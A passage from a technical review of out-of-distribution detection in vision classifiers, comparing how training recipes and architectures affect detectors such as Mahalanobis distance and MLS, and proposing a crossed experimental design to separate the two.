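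This evidence strongly supports the premise that recipes matter when the architecture is fixed, and it doesn't depend on soft labels. It also shows that the earlier finding for KNN, which changes little when v2 weights replace v1, doesn't extend to all detectors that use features. Mahalanobis distance also uses features, but it can fail completely after a change in the learning rate.

MLS shows the opposite pattern on these networks. Its FPR on the unit tests is at most 2.3% for all 54 networks, but it is worse on NINCO, where its FPR ranges from 43% to 62%.

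Müller and Hein suggest that strong weight decay gives the features a useful structure during pretraining, and that a low learning rate preserves it. This explanation is incomplete, because in their own results Mahalanobis distance fails the unit tests on all of the pretrained networks before fine-tuning, with FPRs from 46% to nearly 100%. Fine-tuning at the low learning rate must therefore improve the features as well as preserve their structure.

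#### The effect of pretraining

The best detector depends on the pretraining. On networks that started from CLIP, Mahalanobis distance and other feature scores commonly have FPRs above 90%, and MLS is the best choice. On networks trained only on ImageNet, MLS performs better on NINCO as accuracy rises (rank correlation τ = 0.88), and stronger augmentation generally helps. Mahalanobis distance can do better than MLS on NINCO, but it often fails the unit tests.

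Müller and Hein could study mixup and label smoothing directly only in the networks that started from CLIP, but their conclusions about this group concern augmentation and learning rate. Strong RandAugment gives relatively good results with MLS on the unit tests, and a lower learning rate helps on NINCO. Accuracy is generally a poor guide to out-of-distribution detection, and averaging weights brings no consistent benefit. Because the settings vary together across these networks, estimating the separate effects of mixup and label smoothing would require a regression analysis.

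For someone training a vision transformer, Müller and Hein recommend the following:

1. Pretrain on ImageNet-21k with the larger weight decay, 0.1.
2. Among the resulting networks, choose the one with the highest validation accuracy in pretraining.
3. Fine-tune it on ImageNet with the lower learning rate, 0.01.
4. Use Mahalanobis distance as the detector.

Validation accuracy helps predict out-of-distribution detection once the other settings are fixed. Among networks with the larger weight decay and lower learning rate, those with higher validation accuracy tended to have a lower FPR on NINCO (correlation −0.72). The recommendation applies to ViT-B networks with this kind of pretraining, and Müller and Hein note that the best augmentation and regularization may differ for other model sizes.

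### What existing comparisons can show

A comparison of architectures can easily mix in the effects of training. Zhu and colleagues tested 45 classifiers and concluded that both factors matter. In their tests, ViM's DER99 was 36.5 points worse than MSP's on VGG-19 but 0.14 points better on Swin-B. They present this as an effect of architecture, but the two networks probably differ in training as well, because the convolutional networks come from torchvision and the others from timm.

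To rank recipe against architecture, a study needs several architectures, each trained with the same set of recipes. Few of the published comparisons come close:

| Study | What it varies | Can it rank recipe against architecture? |
|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Five convolutional networks, each with v1 and v2 | Roughly, for convolutional networks |
| Krumpl and colleagues | 56 recipes for ResNet-50, and four other recipes for ViT-B/16 | No, but it shows how much recipes matter for ResNet-50 |
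| Müller and Hein | Many recipes for ViT-B, with two patch sizes | Only for patch size |
| Galil and colleagues | 525 classifiers, with matched pairs for a few methods | No, but the pairs isolate methods such as distillation |
| Zhu and colleagues | 45 classifiers from two libraries | No |

A crossed design would train every architecture with every recipe. For example, researchers could train ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, Swin and ViT models of similar size in four ways: with one-hot labels, with label smoothing, with mixup and CutMix, and with label smoothing, mixup and CutMix combined. Three training runs for each of the 16 combinations would produce 48 networks, all trained only on ImageNet. Repeating the experiment with ImageNet-21k pretraining would double the number to 96 and show whether pretraining changes the answer.

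Optimizer settings are harder to standardise, because a learning rate that suits a ResNet may work poorly for a transformer. Tuning it separately for each architecture would make the accuracy comparison fairer, but the learning rate can itself affect detection. Researchers could train each network at two or three learning rates and report all the results to show whether the ranking depends on the learning rate.

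The comparison would need to cover at least MLS, GEN, KNN and Mahalanobis distance, with separate results for near-OOD images, far-OOD images and noise. For each detector, researchers could compare the average difference between two architectures trained with the same recipe to the average difference between two recipes for the same architecture. They should interpret these averages only if both are larger than the differences between repeated runs. The claim would fail for any detector where changing the architecture makes a larger difference than changing the recipe.
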